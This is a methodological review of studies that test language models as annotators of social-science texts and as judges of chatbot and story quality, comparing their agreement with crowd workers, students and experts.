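The sample had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so chance accuracy is 50%. Corrected for chance, GPT-4 scores 0.87 and the combined crowd 0.71, so the model's lead does not depend on one party being more common. Before that correction, GPT-4 led the average worker by 13 percentage points and the combined answer by 8, which is much less than the lead in the Zurich study. Better quality control is one plausible reason, but the task also differed. GPT-4 beat both trained classifiers in all eleven countries that Törnberg tested, though the crowd and the experts took part only in the American comparison.

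Törnberg also replied to Reiss (2023), who had warned in *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification* that ChatGPT can label the same text differently on different runs. GPT-4's runs agreed with one another far more than the human coders did, but this agreement, too, measures only repeatability.

Guessing an author's party is an unusual kind of annotation. In one tweet, a senator wrote that Down Syndrome Awareness Month helps people see how those with the condition enrich their communities. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten workers guessed Democrat. GPT-4 correctly guessed Republican and, when asked why, linked the message to opposition to abortion. This was an impressive inference about a politician, but a codebook for what the tweet expresses might not allow it. Word counts alone predicted party nearly as well as the average worker, so much of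 this task can be done using statistical associations between language and party. GPT-4's success is good evidence that it knew American politics well, but weaker evidence that it could apply a researcher's own definitions.

Memorisation is also a more serious concern here than in the Zurich study. Senators' tweets circulate online with their names attached, so a model trained on a tweet might have memorised who wrote it. Törnberg ran a supplementary test on randomly selected users, whose party is not public, to check that the model did similarly well on them. Memorised authorship is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. Törnberg did not add a sample of later tweets, as Gilardi and colleagues did.

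### Implicit hate speech

The February study, *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2023), used a more subjective task. Huang and colleagues selected 795 tweets that earlier annotators had labelled as implicitly hateful, meaning that they convey hatred without stating it openly. ChatGPT classified each tweet three times, and the researchers combined the answers. The combined result was hateful for 636 tweets (80%), not hateful for 146 and uncertain for 13.

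The 80% is ChatGPT's recall, because every tweet in the study was already labeled "hateful". A program that answered "yes" every time would have scored 100%, and the study cannot measure how often ChatGPT would label harmless tweets hateful.

Huang and colleagues then asked MTurk workers about the 159 tweets on which ChatGPT had not confirmed the original label. Three workers judged each tweet, scoring it 1 for hateful, −1 for not hateful and 0 for unsure. Their average was −0.41, closer to ChatGPT's judgment than to the original annotators'. This is reasonable evidence that many disputed labels were debatable. It does not show that ChatGPT was the better annotator overall, because the workers never saw the 636 tweets that ChatGPT had called hateful and might have rejected some of those labels too.

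Other workers saw the same tweets with an explanation attached. ChatGPT's explanations lowered the average by 0.11, to −0.52, while the original annotators' explanations raised it by 0.70, to 0.29. Huang and colleagues considered the human explanations less convincing because 0.29 is closer to zero, but those explanations changed the average far more. They spelled out a hateful meaning, such as "non-white people are enemies" for a tweet about a white nationalist group, and many workers accepted it. Explanations from either source can sway the people checking the labels, so a check on a model's labels should begin with the text alone.

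### The workers' reply

The first organised response to the Zurich preprint came from Turkopticon, a group that campaigns for better conditions for MTurk workers. Turkopticon's *Beware the Hype* objects that the study covered only tweets, had not been peer reviewed, and encouraged requesters to treat workers as a cost to cut. It adds that ChatGPT depends on human annotators and that labelling is a matter of judgement. Krystal Kauffman, who helps lead the group, also asked in Vice whether GPT-4 would produce the same results and whether they would hold a year later.

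Later work answered some of these objections. The study passed peer review in July with news articles added and its main finding intact. In the 2024 follow-up, GPT-4 beat the workers on every task. The objection about scope still partly stands. Gilardi told Vice that the tests used English tweets and relatively few tasks, and the published samples are also in English.

Gilardi and colleagues did depend on human annotators, since people had helped to train ChatGPT and students supplied the labels it was scored against. The study could not have shown ChatGPT to be accurate without human labels, though this does not mean that a person must label each new tweet. The point about judgement is more persuasive for hate speech than for a question such as whether a tweet mentions Section 230. In Huang and colleagues' study, raters changed their answers about hate speech depending on the explanation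 they saw. The concern about workers' livelihoods would remain even if every model label were correct.

Turkopticon's best argument is that requesters who get poor labels often blame bots or unskilled workers when the fault lies in the task's design. Törnberg's pilot supports part of this, since workers on the same platform went from chance to about 80% accuracy once the requester added proper checks. However, those checks removed careless workers and did not make the task clearer. In the Zurich study, even Masters scored close to chance on stance, and the published figures cannot show whether they were careless or had misunderstood instructions written for trained students. Control questions like Törnberg's would have helped separate the two explanations, because a worker confused by a codebook can still answer an obvious question correctly.

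## Replications across many labelling tasks

Gilardi and colleagues tested ChatGPT only on texts about content moderation and US politics. Researchers who want to label other texts need to know how much a model's performance varies between tasks. Several teams have measured this by collecting texts that people had already labelled for other studies, running models on all of them, and comparing the scores.

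### Public datasets

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Reproduce Human-Generated Labels?*, ran gpt-3.5-turbo on five collections of tweets, 35,618 in all. Its accuracy averaged 61% and ranged only from 57% to 65% across the collections. Performance varied far more between individual labels within a collection. Among tweets about Covid-19 and Asian people, the model found 97% of those that human annotators had labelled hateful, but only 35% of the tweets it labelled hateful had that label from the annotators. Errors like these distorted the totals for each label, and in this case the model labelled nearly three times as many tweets hateful as the annotators did.

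| Category | Share in the reference labels | Share in ChatGPT's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Asian hate | 18.7% | 51.7% |
| Written by a bot | 46.1% | 10.9% |
| Pro-Ukraine | 42.5% | 16.3% |
| Pro-Russia | 24.5% | 31.0% |

Pro-Ukrainian tweets clearly outnumber pro-Russian ones in the reference labels, but ChatGPT labelled almost twice as many tweets pro-Russian as pro-Ukrainian. A researcher relying on ChatGPT's labels would have drawn the opposite conclusion about the debate. These results probably understate what the model could do, because the prompt gave only a topic and the label names, without definitions. The bot task may also have been impossible for anyone, since its reference labels record which account posted a tweet, and a reader often cannot tell that from the text.

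In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) tested 13 models on 25 public benchmarks, 20 of which were labelling tasks. Each score is an average over five prompt wordings. For 17 tasks, they also calculated the best model's kappa with the reference labels. Kappa was between 0.40 and 0.65 on eight tasks, between 0.20 and 0.38 on four, and 0.15 or lower on five. On misinformation, the best model agreed with the reference labels slightly better (0.55) than the original human annotators had agreed with one another (0.51).

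Models did best where the labels had their everyday meanings, as with emotions (0.65) and stances (0.58). They did worst on empathy in online mental health conversations (0.04), where the labels come from a scheme designed by experts. In a task on implicit hate speech, the codebook reserved the label "stereotypical" for texts that attribute a characteristic to a group. OpenAI's models used it far too often, and 86% of the texts that wrongly received it merely contained a word for an identity group.

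Some apparent model errors were mistakes in the reference labels. Ziems and colleagues examined 50 texts for which no model chose the reference emotion, and judged the reference label wrong in at least 18 of them.

Newer models do better on the same benchmarks. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared 19 of them with the 2023 results. The best new model for each task beat the old GPT-4 score, except on stance and character tropes (stock types of fictional character). Picking the best model separately for each task somewhat favors the new models, because a researcher starting a new project doesn't know in advance which one will do best.

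### Memorised test data and unpublished labels

Results on public benchmarks may also reflect memorised labels, a problem researchers call contamination. When this happens, the benchmark score overestimates how well the model will label new texts.

Pangakis and colleagues designed their replication to address this problem by using only datasets that were not openly available. The datasets covered 27 yes-or-no tasks from 11 recent articles, mostly in political science, psychology and general science journals. Some of the texts, which included tweets and speeches in Congress, may well have been in GPT-4's training data, but the labels, such as a coder's judgement that a particular tweet criticised an academic paper, almost certainly were not.

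GPT-4 received the original codebook, or a description from the article if the codebook was unavailable. The researchers compared its first labels with the human ones, revised the instructions at most once, and then scored the model on fresh texts.

| Measure | Lowest | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
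| Precision | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The median accuracy of 0.85 overstates how well GPT-4 did. In the median task, about a quarter of the texts were positive, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored roughly 0.75. The median F1 of 0.707 is a fairer measure. On eight tasks, precision and recall were both above 0.7, which is good enough for many purposes. On nine tasks, at least one of them was below 0.5, meaning that GPT-4 missed more than half of the positives, was wrong about most of the texts it marked positive, or both.

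GPT-4's recall was higher than its precision on 20 of the 27 tasks, which means it marked more texts as positive than the human coders did, as ChatGPT had with hate speech. At the median precision and recall, the excess is about 28%. GPT-4 is therefore more useful for a first search, with people checking the positives, than for estimating how common something is.

Results also varied within a single dataset. On one collection of congressional speeches about immigration, F1 was 0.81 for one label and 0.26 for another. A good result on one label is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another, even when the texts are the same.

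In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a later account of the same replication, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) looked for patterns in the failures. GPT-4 did well on tasks close to summarising, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto concerned the past, the present or the future. It did badly at distinguishing national, racial and religious identities and at inferring the context of a conversation. The length and reading difficulty of the texts made no difference.

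They suggest that GPT-4 may have scored lower than in earlier studies because it could not have memorised the labels. This is plausible, but the replication does not establish it, since these tasks may also have been harder than the public ones. Either way, the unpublished datasets are the better guide for someone planning a project, because new texts have no existing labels for the model to have memorised.

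Rewriting the instructions brought only small gains, and changing the temperature had no clear effect. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) tested prompts on two social science tasks and still found that performance depended on the prompt, the task and the model. Like Pangakis and colleagues, it concludes that researchers should validate a model on each new task.

### The consistency score

Pangakis and colleagues calculated a consistency score from their repeated runs of GPT-4. They set the temperature to 0.6, high enough for the answers to vary. They used the most common answer as the label, and the score was the share of runs that returned it. For example, if five of seven runs return "yes", the label is "yes" and the score is 5/7, or about 0.71.

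GPT-4 was 19.4 percentage points more accurate on texts with a score of 1, where every run agreed, than on the rest. The score therefore helps to find difficult texts, but it misses most of the errors. If overall accuracy was about 85.5%, the average across tasks, then accuracy was roughly 88% on the fully consistent texts and 69% on the others. Since 85% of the texts were fully consistent, they contained about two thirds of the errors. A researcher who reviewed only the inconsistent texts would miss them. To estimate how many there are, people have to read a random sample that includes fully consistent texts.

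### Small classifiers trained on human labels

Instead of using a chatbot, researchers can train a small classifier on texts they have labelled by hand. In the comparison by Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues, GPT-4 matched one such classifier, DistilBERT, on political content. DistilBERT is a small language model that runs free on a researcher's own computer, and they trained it on tweets from a set of 1,000 for each task. No other model came close to DistilBERT on exemplars. FLAN-T5-XXL, an open model from Google, did well on political content but was among the worst at finding exemplars.

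The word "exemplar" may have contributed to the chatbots' trouble, because it usually means someone worth imitating, while this codebook uses it for any person mentioned in relation to a news story, even someone who only comments on it. By that definition, 43% of the tweets contained an exemplar. GPT-4 missed the most exemplars when its prompt was generic and contained no examples. A trained classifier doesn't depend on the word's everyday meaning, because it learns from the labelled tweets how the coders used it.

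Whether training a classifier is worthwhile depends on how many labels are available. Pangakis and Wolken compared GPT-4 with BERT, a model of the same kind as DistilBERT. GPT-4 did better on 18 of 27 tasks when BERT was trained on 250 labelled texts, but BERT did better on 10 of the 14 tasks that had enough data to train it on 1,000. The 1,000 expert labels in the earlier budget would often have been enough to train a competitive classifier, though the researcher would have needed more labels to test it.

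Trained classifiers remained competitive in 2026. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, the best new models still trailed on 9 of 17 tasks behind the classifiers that Ziems and colleagues had trained in 2023. Mistakes in the reference labels may explain part of this result, because a classifier trained on a dataset can learn its coders' habits, including their regular errors, and gain points for repeating them. Contamination cannot explain it, since that would have helped the newer models.

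### Researchers' definitions and everyday meanings

Social scientists often define familiar words in their own ways. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give the example of "protest". One project's count of protests includes rallies in support of a person or policy, while another's explicitly excludes them. A model that applies the word's general meaning will give both projects the same labels, so at least one project will be measuring the wrong thing.

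Halterman and Keith tested small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) on three political science codebooks, which covered violence in Pakistan, protests in the United States, and party manifestos (142 categories). Without further training, the two models they evaluated fully had F1 scores between 0.14 and 0.65. The highest score was for US protests, where always choosing the most common category would have scored 0.51.

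Low scores alone do not show that a model is ignoring the definitions, so Halterman and Keith changed the codebook for Pakistan and watched how the labels changed:

- In one test, they added a rule that a category does not apply if the text discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the text. A model that follows the codebook should drop the label only when both additions are present. The models did poorly across the four combinations.
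- In another, they replaced the category names with uninformative ones such as "LABEL_1", keeping the definitions. Performance fell.
- They also swapped the names, so that the definition of a riot, for example, could appear under the name of a different category. Performance fell here too.

Swapping the category names is a harsh test, since a person would probably make mistakes too. But together with the individual mistakes, the tests are good evidence that these models relied heavily on category names. One model labelled a statement supporting education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook explicitly excluded education from that category. Another text mentioned a "rally" in its first sentence and was labelled as one, although it fitted the definition of a demonstration.

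Further training on about 21,000 human-labelled reports from Pakistan raised one model's F1 from 0.53 to 0.82, but most projects have far fewer labels.

Halterman and Keith expected better models to beat the scores they reported, and newer models have. In 2026, Nakamura and colleagues gave the Pakistan codebook to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose labels agreed with the original ones at alphas of 0.64 and 0.67. Three doctoral students using the same codebook averaged 0.46. The newer models may follow long codebooks better, but they may also have seen some of the labelled data in training, because Halterman and Keith had published it. Their agreement with the original labels also doesn't show whether they would pass the elephant test.

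A model can only follow a definition that someone has written. Halterman and Keith (2026) warn in *What is a protest anyway?* that researchers who use models are tempted to skip writing one. Human annotators who receive only the word "protest" will ask what counts as one, but a model will label every text anyway.

### Fourteen political science studies in 2026

So far, the replications have scored models against reference labels, which counts every disagreement as the model's error. Nakamura and colleagues instead asked whether a model agrees with people as closely as people agree with one another.

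They chose one concept from each of the 14 studies, such as negative campaigning, gun control or climate security. The three doctoral students and 13 models labelled the same texts using the same codebooks. The students worked separately and did not discuss hard cases. The oldest model, Mistral 7B, dates from May 2024 and the newest, GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The results below are grouped by how well the students agreed on each study.

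| | Seven more reliable tasks | Seven less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Students with one another, average alpha | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with students, alpha, all models except Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' raw agreement with one student when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models' raw agreement with one student when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |

On the more reliable tasks, the best models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, while the weakest models agreed with them noticeably less. On the less reliable tasks, the models matched or exceeded the students, but this was an easy standard to meet because the students disagreed more with one another. When they labelled emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches, their agreement was no better than chance.

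Crowd workers did worse than the models. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 of them, blocked copying and pasting to discourage the use of chatbots, and gave each worker 20 texts from one study. Half were texts on which the models agreed most, and the rest were those on which they agreed least. On these texts, the models' average alpha with the students was about 0.13 higher than the crowd's. The crowd's raw agreement with the students was 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing between two labels. This extends the Zurich group's finding to newer models, more topics and a different platform.

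### Texts that divide people

In the lower half of the table, models disagreed with a student more often when the other students also disagreed. The models also disagreed with one another more often on texts where the students were split. Two models picked at random from the 13, allowing the same one twice, had a 25% chance of giving different labels on those texts, compared with 7.5% on texts where the students were unanimous. These figures are for the more reliable tasks, and the figures for the other tasks were similar.

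Some texts divide readers. For example, one manifesto remarked that nobody needs a safety net unless the health system has become a high-wire act. Whether this is moral rhetoric depends on how much the reader thinks the image implies about fairness and care.

Specialists and models found the same texts difficult. Five political scientists with relevant expertise labelled 20 texts from one of two studies. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, and 60% of the time where the models agreed least. The sample is small, but it suggests that disagreement between models is a good way to find texts that need a clearer rule. It will not find every problem, because even where the models were nearly unanimous, their labels differed from the specialists' about 10% of the time.

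Ambiguity therefore explains some of the poor scores in earlier replications, but probably not all of them. Pangakis and Wolken found that GPT-4 did badly on tasks where human coders had agreed poorly, as Nakamura and colleagues would expect. Among the other tasks, however, higher human agreement hardly predicted better performance. The exemplar task, where human agreement was high, is one example.

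Newer models also have trouble with some specialised material. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) tested seven models on 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures, using a scheme of 115 features. Some of the models were very small, though. Because a single expert had labelled nearly all the features, we also can't tell how much of the difficulty human coders would share.

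*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) suggests that when a task's ambiguity limits agreement, a researcher who keeps adjusting a prompt to match the human labels more closely may be teaching the model the coders' biases and random choices.

### A clearer codebook

The rewritten codebook raised the students' alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64 in a study of what US officials told their leaders during Cold War crises. The students labelled references to an adversary's domestic politics. With the new codebook, agreement between the students and several recent models also reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer codebook.

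The students labelled the same texts twice and had written the new rules themselves, so familiarity may explain some of their improvement. Different crowd workers used the old and new codebooks, so familiarity cannot explain why those with the new one disagreed less among themselves. However, their agreement with the students did not rise by a statistically clear amount.

### How far the equivalence goes

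Nakamura and colleagues conclude that models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent" as coders. Their study supports this for untrained readers working from the same written instructions, but it does not show that models match a trained team. The students had no practice round and did not discuss hard cases, though content analysts recommend both. Their agreement was therefore probably lower than trained coders would reach, and easier for a model to match.

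The coders were the researchers themselves, who knew what they hoped to find. To check their labels, they compared them with the original annotators' labels in three of the studies, and found that they disagreed with those annotators no more than with one another. GPT-5.5 had also helped them write the 14 codebooks from descriptions in the published articles, which might have led to wording that suits models. But the main result held when they repeated the comparison with three detailed codebooks written by other researchers. With one of these, on nostalgia in party politics, the original coders averaged an alpha of 0.56 with one another, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.54 with them.

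With 100 texts per study, the figures for any single concept are imprecise, especially for rare categories. The averages are more reliable, but they can hide a model's poor performance on a particular task, which matters most to a researcher who has only that task.

Even perfect agreement between models and students would not prove the labels were valid, because models learn from text that people wrote and may well share some of people's misreadings.

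### Bounds for ambiguous texts

Some texts remain ambiguous under any reasonable codebook. Forcing them into a category makes a result look more precise than it is. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead. For the share of positive texts, it runs between two extremes:

lower bound = positive labels on clear texts / all texts

upper bound = (positive labels on clear texts + all ambiguous texts) / all texts

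If 100 speeches contain 30 clear positives, 60 clear negatives and 10 ambiguous cases, the share of positives is between 30% and 40%, however the ambiguous cases are classified.

People can't check every text in a large collection for ambiguity, so the method first estimates which texts are ambiguous from disagreement between models, then corrects that estimate with a human sample. Suppose several models label 1,000 speeches, and their majority vote marks 300 as positive. Disagreement between the models flags 100 speeches as ambiguous, including 50 of the 300. The first estimate of the range for the positive share is therefore 25% (if no ambiguous speeches count as positive) to 35% (if all of them do).

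A researcher then reads a random sample of 200 speeches, each representing five. She finds eight ambiguous speeches that the models had not flagged and four flagged speeches that are clear. Multiplying by five adds 40 ambiguous speeches and removes 20, for a total of 120. If half the speeches in each group have positive labels, 60 of the 120 do, and the corrected range is 24% to 36%.

This simple version assumes the models label every clear text correctly. A fuller version also uses the human sample to correct wrong labels on clear texts. Both versions depend on the reader's judgement of what is ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues advise readers to mark a text as ambiguous whenever they cannot rule out another defensible label, because overlooking ambiguous texts makes the range too narrow.

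They applied the method to 4,525 passages about climate change from United Nations speeches. The original study asked which states present climate change as a security issue. Its definition required both the language of existential threat and a role for the Security Council. One speaker called climate change a "grave threat to humankind's survival" without mentioning the council, and readers could reasonably classify that passage either way.

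In a random sample of 200 passages, only 24 (12%) were ambiguous, but different defensible labels for such passages could reverse the sign of an estimated difference between groups of states. The bounds are cautious because they allow for the unlikely case in which every ambiguous passage counts in the direction that changes the result most. An analysis that gives every passage a single label produces a much narrower estimate, with no sign that the conclusion depends on how a few dozen words about survival are read.

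## Model ratings of machine-written text

With a codebook, annotators can usually decide whether a speech treats climate change as a security issue. Rules for rating whether a story is enjoyable, or which of two chatbot answers is more helpful, are much harder to write. Many developers now get such ratings from language models. Because these ratings have no correct answer to be checked against, researchers mostly test whether a model agrees with people as much as people agree with one another.

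### Rating formats

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe three ways to use a model judge:

- In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie.
- In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score, for example from 1 to 10.
- In reference-guided grading, it also receives a solution to compare the answer with.

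Pairwise comparison can expose small differences, but it can't show whether either answer is good. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 15 pairs for six systems to 435 for thirty. Single-answer grading needs only one rating per answer and lets developers set a pass mark. However, it can miss subtle differences, and the scores may shift when developers change judges.

A reference answer helps a model rater most when the answers being rated can be plainly wrong. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two weaker models' answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct, even though it could solve some of these problems when asked separately. It failed in 6 trials when the prompt told it to work out the solution first, and in 3 when the prompt included a solution it had written beforehand without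 seeing the two answers.

When a task has no single solution, a rubric can divide quality into separate requirements, such as whether a medical answer names the right diagnosis. Each requirement is close to a yes-or-no label, so the judge's task is closer to annotation, and agreement with humans tends to be higher. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Agreement was 89% for checking single facts in hospital summaries and 73% for rating mental-health counselling. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a small judge, GPT-5.4-mini, gave the same label as trained annotators on 95% of 3,864 rubric items, though all the answers came from one model and the figure is not corrected for chance.

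### Stories by people and by GPT-2

*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) reports one of the first tests of a model judge, from the weeks after ChatGPT's release. The test used 200 stories that members of a Reddit forum had written from prompts, and 200 that GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, wrote from the same prompts. Three certified English teachers rated all 400 stories from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Four models, including ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 (a late version of GPT-3), answered the same questions.

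The table gives figures for the human stories before each slash and for GPT-2's stories after it. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two raters order the stories. It is the share of story pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Quality | Teachers' mean | text-davinci-003's mean | Tau, text-davinci-003 with teachers | Tau, one teacher with another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
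| Grammar | 3.76 / 3.56 | 4.22 / 4.07 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.25 / 0.15 |
| Cohesiveness | 4.29 / 3.19 | 4.54 / 4.26 | 0.18 / 0.14 | 0.26 / 0.18 |
| Likability | 3.78 / 2.59 | 3.99 / 3.84 | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.09 / 0.12 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.35 / 2.38 | 4.40 / 4.02 | 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.38 / 0.41 |

Like the teachers, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT gave the human stories higher average scores on every quality, although ChatGPT's ratings were lower than the teachers' in nearly every case. The two weaker models, T0 and text-curie-001, did not clearly rate either group of stories higher.

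Agreement on single stories was much weaker. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means that text-davinci-003 and the teachers ranked 56% of pairs of stories in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even the highest tau, 0.43, corresponds to about 72%.

A judge can be this weak on single items and still rank two systems correctly, because random errors shrink when many ratings are averaged. For cohesiveness, text-davinci-003 rated human stories 0.28 points higher on average than GPT-2 stories, while its ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.46. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random human story would outscore a random GPT-2 story only about two times in three. With 200 stories of each kind, however, the standard error of the difference is about 0.05, so a gap of 0.28 is very unlikely to be chance. Researchers therefore distinguish agreement on the ranking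 of systems (system-level) from agreement on single texts (item-level). A developer needs system-level agreement to choose between two chatbots and item-level agreement to filter out bad answers.

Averaging does not remove errors that are all in the same direction. Chiang and Lee noticed that ChatGPT tended to rate violent or impolite stories low on likability. A system that wrote darker fiction would lose points whether or not human readers minded, and a larger sample would make its low rank look more certain.

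The low item-level figures are partly due to disagreement among the teachers, who hardly agreed with one another either. On likability, text-davinci-003 agreed with the teachers more than they agreed with each other. That comparison slightly favors the model, because its tau is computed against the average of three teachers' ratings, which is more stable than any one teacher's rating. Despite this advantage, the model agreed with the teachers less than they agreed with each other on grammar and cohesiveness.

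Telling GPT-2's stories from human ones was also an easy test of ranking. The teachers had rated all of GPT-2's stories before the human ones, so Chiang and Lee had three new teachers rate the stories in shuffled order. The difference in grammar scores almost disappeared (3.89 for the human stories, 3.88 for GPT-2's), but the differences in the other three qualities remained. Scores from different raters also can't be compared directly. For example, text-davinci-003 gave GPT-2's stories 3.84 for likability, which was higher than the teachers' score for the human stories.

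### What "over 80%" agreement meant

Zheng and colleagues tested model judges on a harder and more practical task, comparing answers from chatbots. They wrote a set of 80 two-part questions called MT-bench, on subjects from creative writing to coding, and collected answers from six models. The weakest was LLaMA-13B, an open model without chatbot training, and the strongest was GPT-4 itself. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared two anonymous answers at a time. Each person judged at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes.

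GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, because judges often favour whichever answer comes first. If its verdict changed with the order, Zheng and colleagues counted it as a tie. They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters, for example GPT-4 and one of the people, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. These are the results for the first part of each question:

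| | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% | 50% |
| One person with another | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 with one person | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 with the human majority | 67% | 85% |
| One person with the human majority | 81% | 90% |

The paper's headline figure of "over 80%" comes from the right-hand column, which includes only the comparisons in which both raters picked a winner. GPT-4 and people both did so in 859 of 1,343 comparisons. With ties included, they agreed on about two thirds of comparisons.

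Leaving out ties can also make a poor judge look good. Zheng and colleagues ran the same test on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. Without ties, agreement with the visitors was 83% for GPT-3.5, 84% for Claude and 87% for GPT-4. With ties, it fell to 54%, 53% and 64%. GPT-3.5 and Claude reached fewer firm verdicts than GPT-4, partly because they changed their verdicts more often when the order of the answers was reversed.

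In the table, GPT-4 agrees with people slightly more than they agree with one another, but this does not make it a better judge than a person. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. A random pair of them agrees one time in three, whereas a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues point out this problem and add a comparison with the majority vote, which GPT-4 matches less often than individual people do. The human figures in that comparison are probably somewhat inflated, because each person's own vote helps form the majority.

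The agreement rate also depends on which chatbots are compared. Excluding ties, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A developer comparing two versions of the same chatbot will probably see agreement near 70%.

Finally, the votes record which answer people preferred overall, combining accuracy, relevance and creativity in one choice. When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. People found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. As in the hate speech study by Huang and colleagues, this is evidence that the explanations were persuasive, but it doesn't show whether they were right.

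### Agreement across twenty tasks

By 2024 many researchers were using model judges on tasks far from the ones that had first made them popular. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 datasets with existing human ratings, covering more than 70,000 items. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, for scores. They also calculated how well one person's ratings matched the group's combined ratings where several people had rated each item.

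| Task | Measure | GPT-4o with people | One person with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of generated recipes | correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of news summaries | correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| English–German translation (2020) | correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Replies in casual conversation (Persona Chat) | correlation | 0.22 | 0.61 |
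| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

Bavaresco and colleagues call the last column an upper bound, but the recipe scores exceed it. This is possible because a single person's ratings are noisy, so a more consistent rater can agree more closely with the group. On most datasets with an upper bound, though, the models scored well below it.

Models did best at judging whether an answer followed instructions and at rating the steps of mathematical solutions. They consistently did badly at rating how engaging a text was, and worst at rating toxicity and safety. Refusals explain part of the safety results. Models often declined to label these tasks, especially medical ones, and the researchers filled each gap with a randomly drawn human label. But random labels pull kappa towards zero, so they cannot explain GPT-4o's score of −0.24, which means it disagreed with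 the human raters more often than chance would produce. No single model was best for every quality, and asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help.

All the models matched non-experts better than experts when giving scores. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as models might, but call this speculative. The tasks may also explain the difference, since experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets. With newer judges, the pattern can reverse. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), experts and crowd workers rated the same summaries, and two of the newer judges agreed more with the experts on every quality except fluency.

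The models matched human ratings better on text written by people than on text written by machines, a more worrying result for anyone who wants to evaluate AI systems. One possible reason is that models favour machine-written text, including their own. But the two kinds of text again came from different tasks, which could also explain the difference.

### Current judges in medicine, law and business

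The judges in these studies are now obsolete, and newer ones are much better at the subjects they have to assess. Expert fields are a good test of them, because expert ratings are expensive and mistakes are serious. Four studies from 2026 allow a comparison between experts' agreement with one another and a judge's agreement with experts, or something close to it:

- Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected physicians' scores for answers to five kinds of clinical task and compared them with scores from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, among other models.
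- Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians and nine models mark short answers to 200 exam-style questions as correct or incorrect.
- *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge with human raters on legal questions that have an official answer. The raters were two of the researchers, who did not need legal training because they had the official answers in front of them.
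- Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, asked 47 business experts to assess six leading models' advice on 413 realistic decisions, with two experts per answer, and gave the same job to DeepSeek v4-Pro.

| Task | Measure | People with one another | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning (NEJM Healer cases) | agreement | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency department cases | agreement | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
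| Landmark diagnostic cases | agreement | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| *NEJM* case conferences | agreement | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Decisions on treatment and management | agreement | 95% | 84% (Claude) |
| German clinical exam answers | kappa | 0.71 | 0.69 (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Legal questions with official answers | kappa | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Business advice | Kendall's tau | 0.34 to 0.43 | 0.47 to 0.51 |

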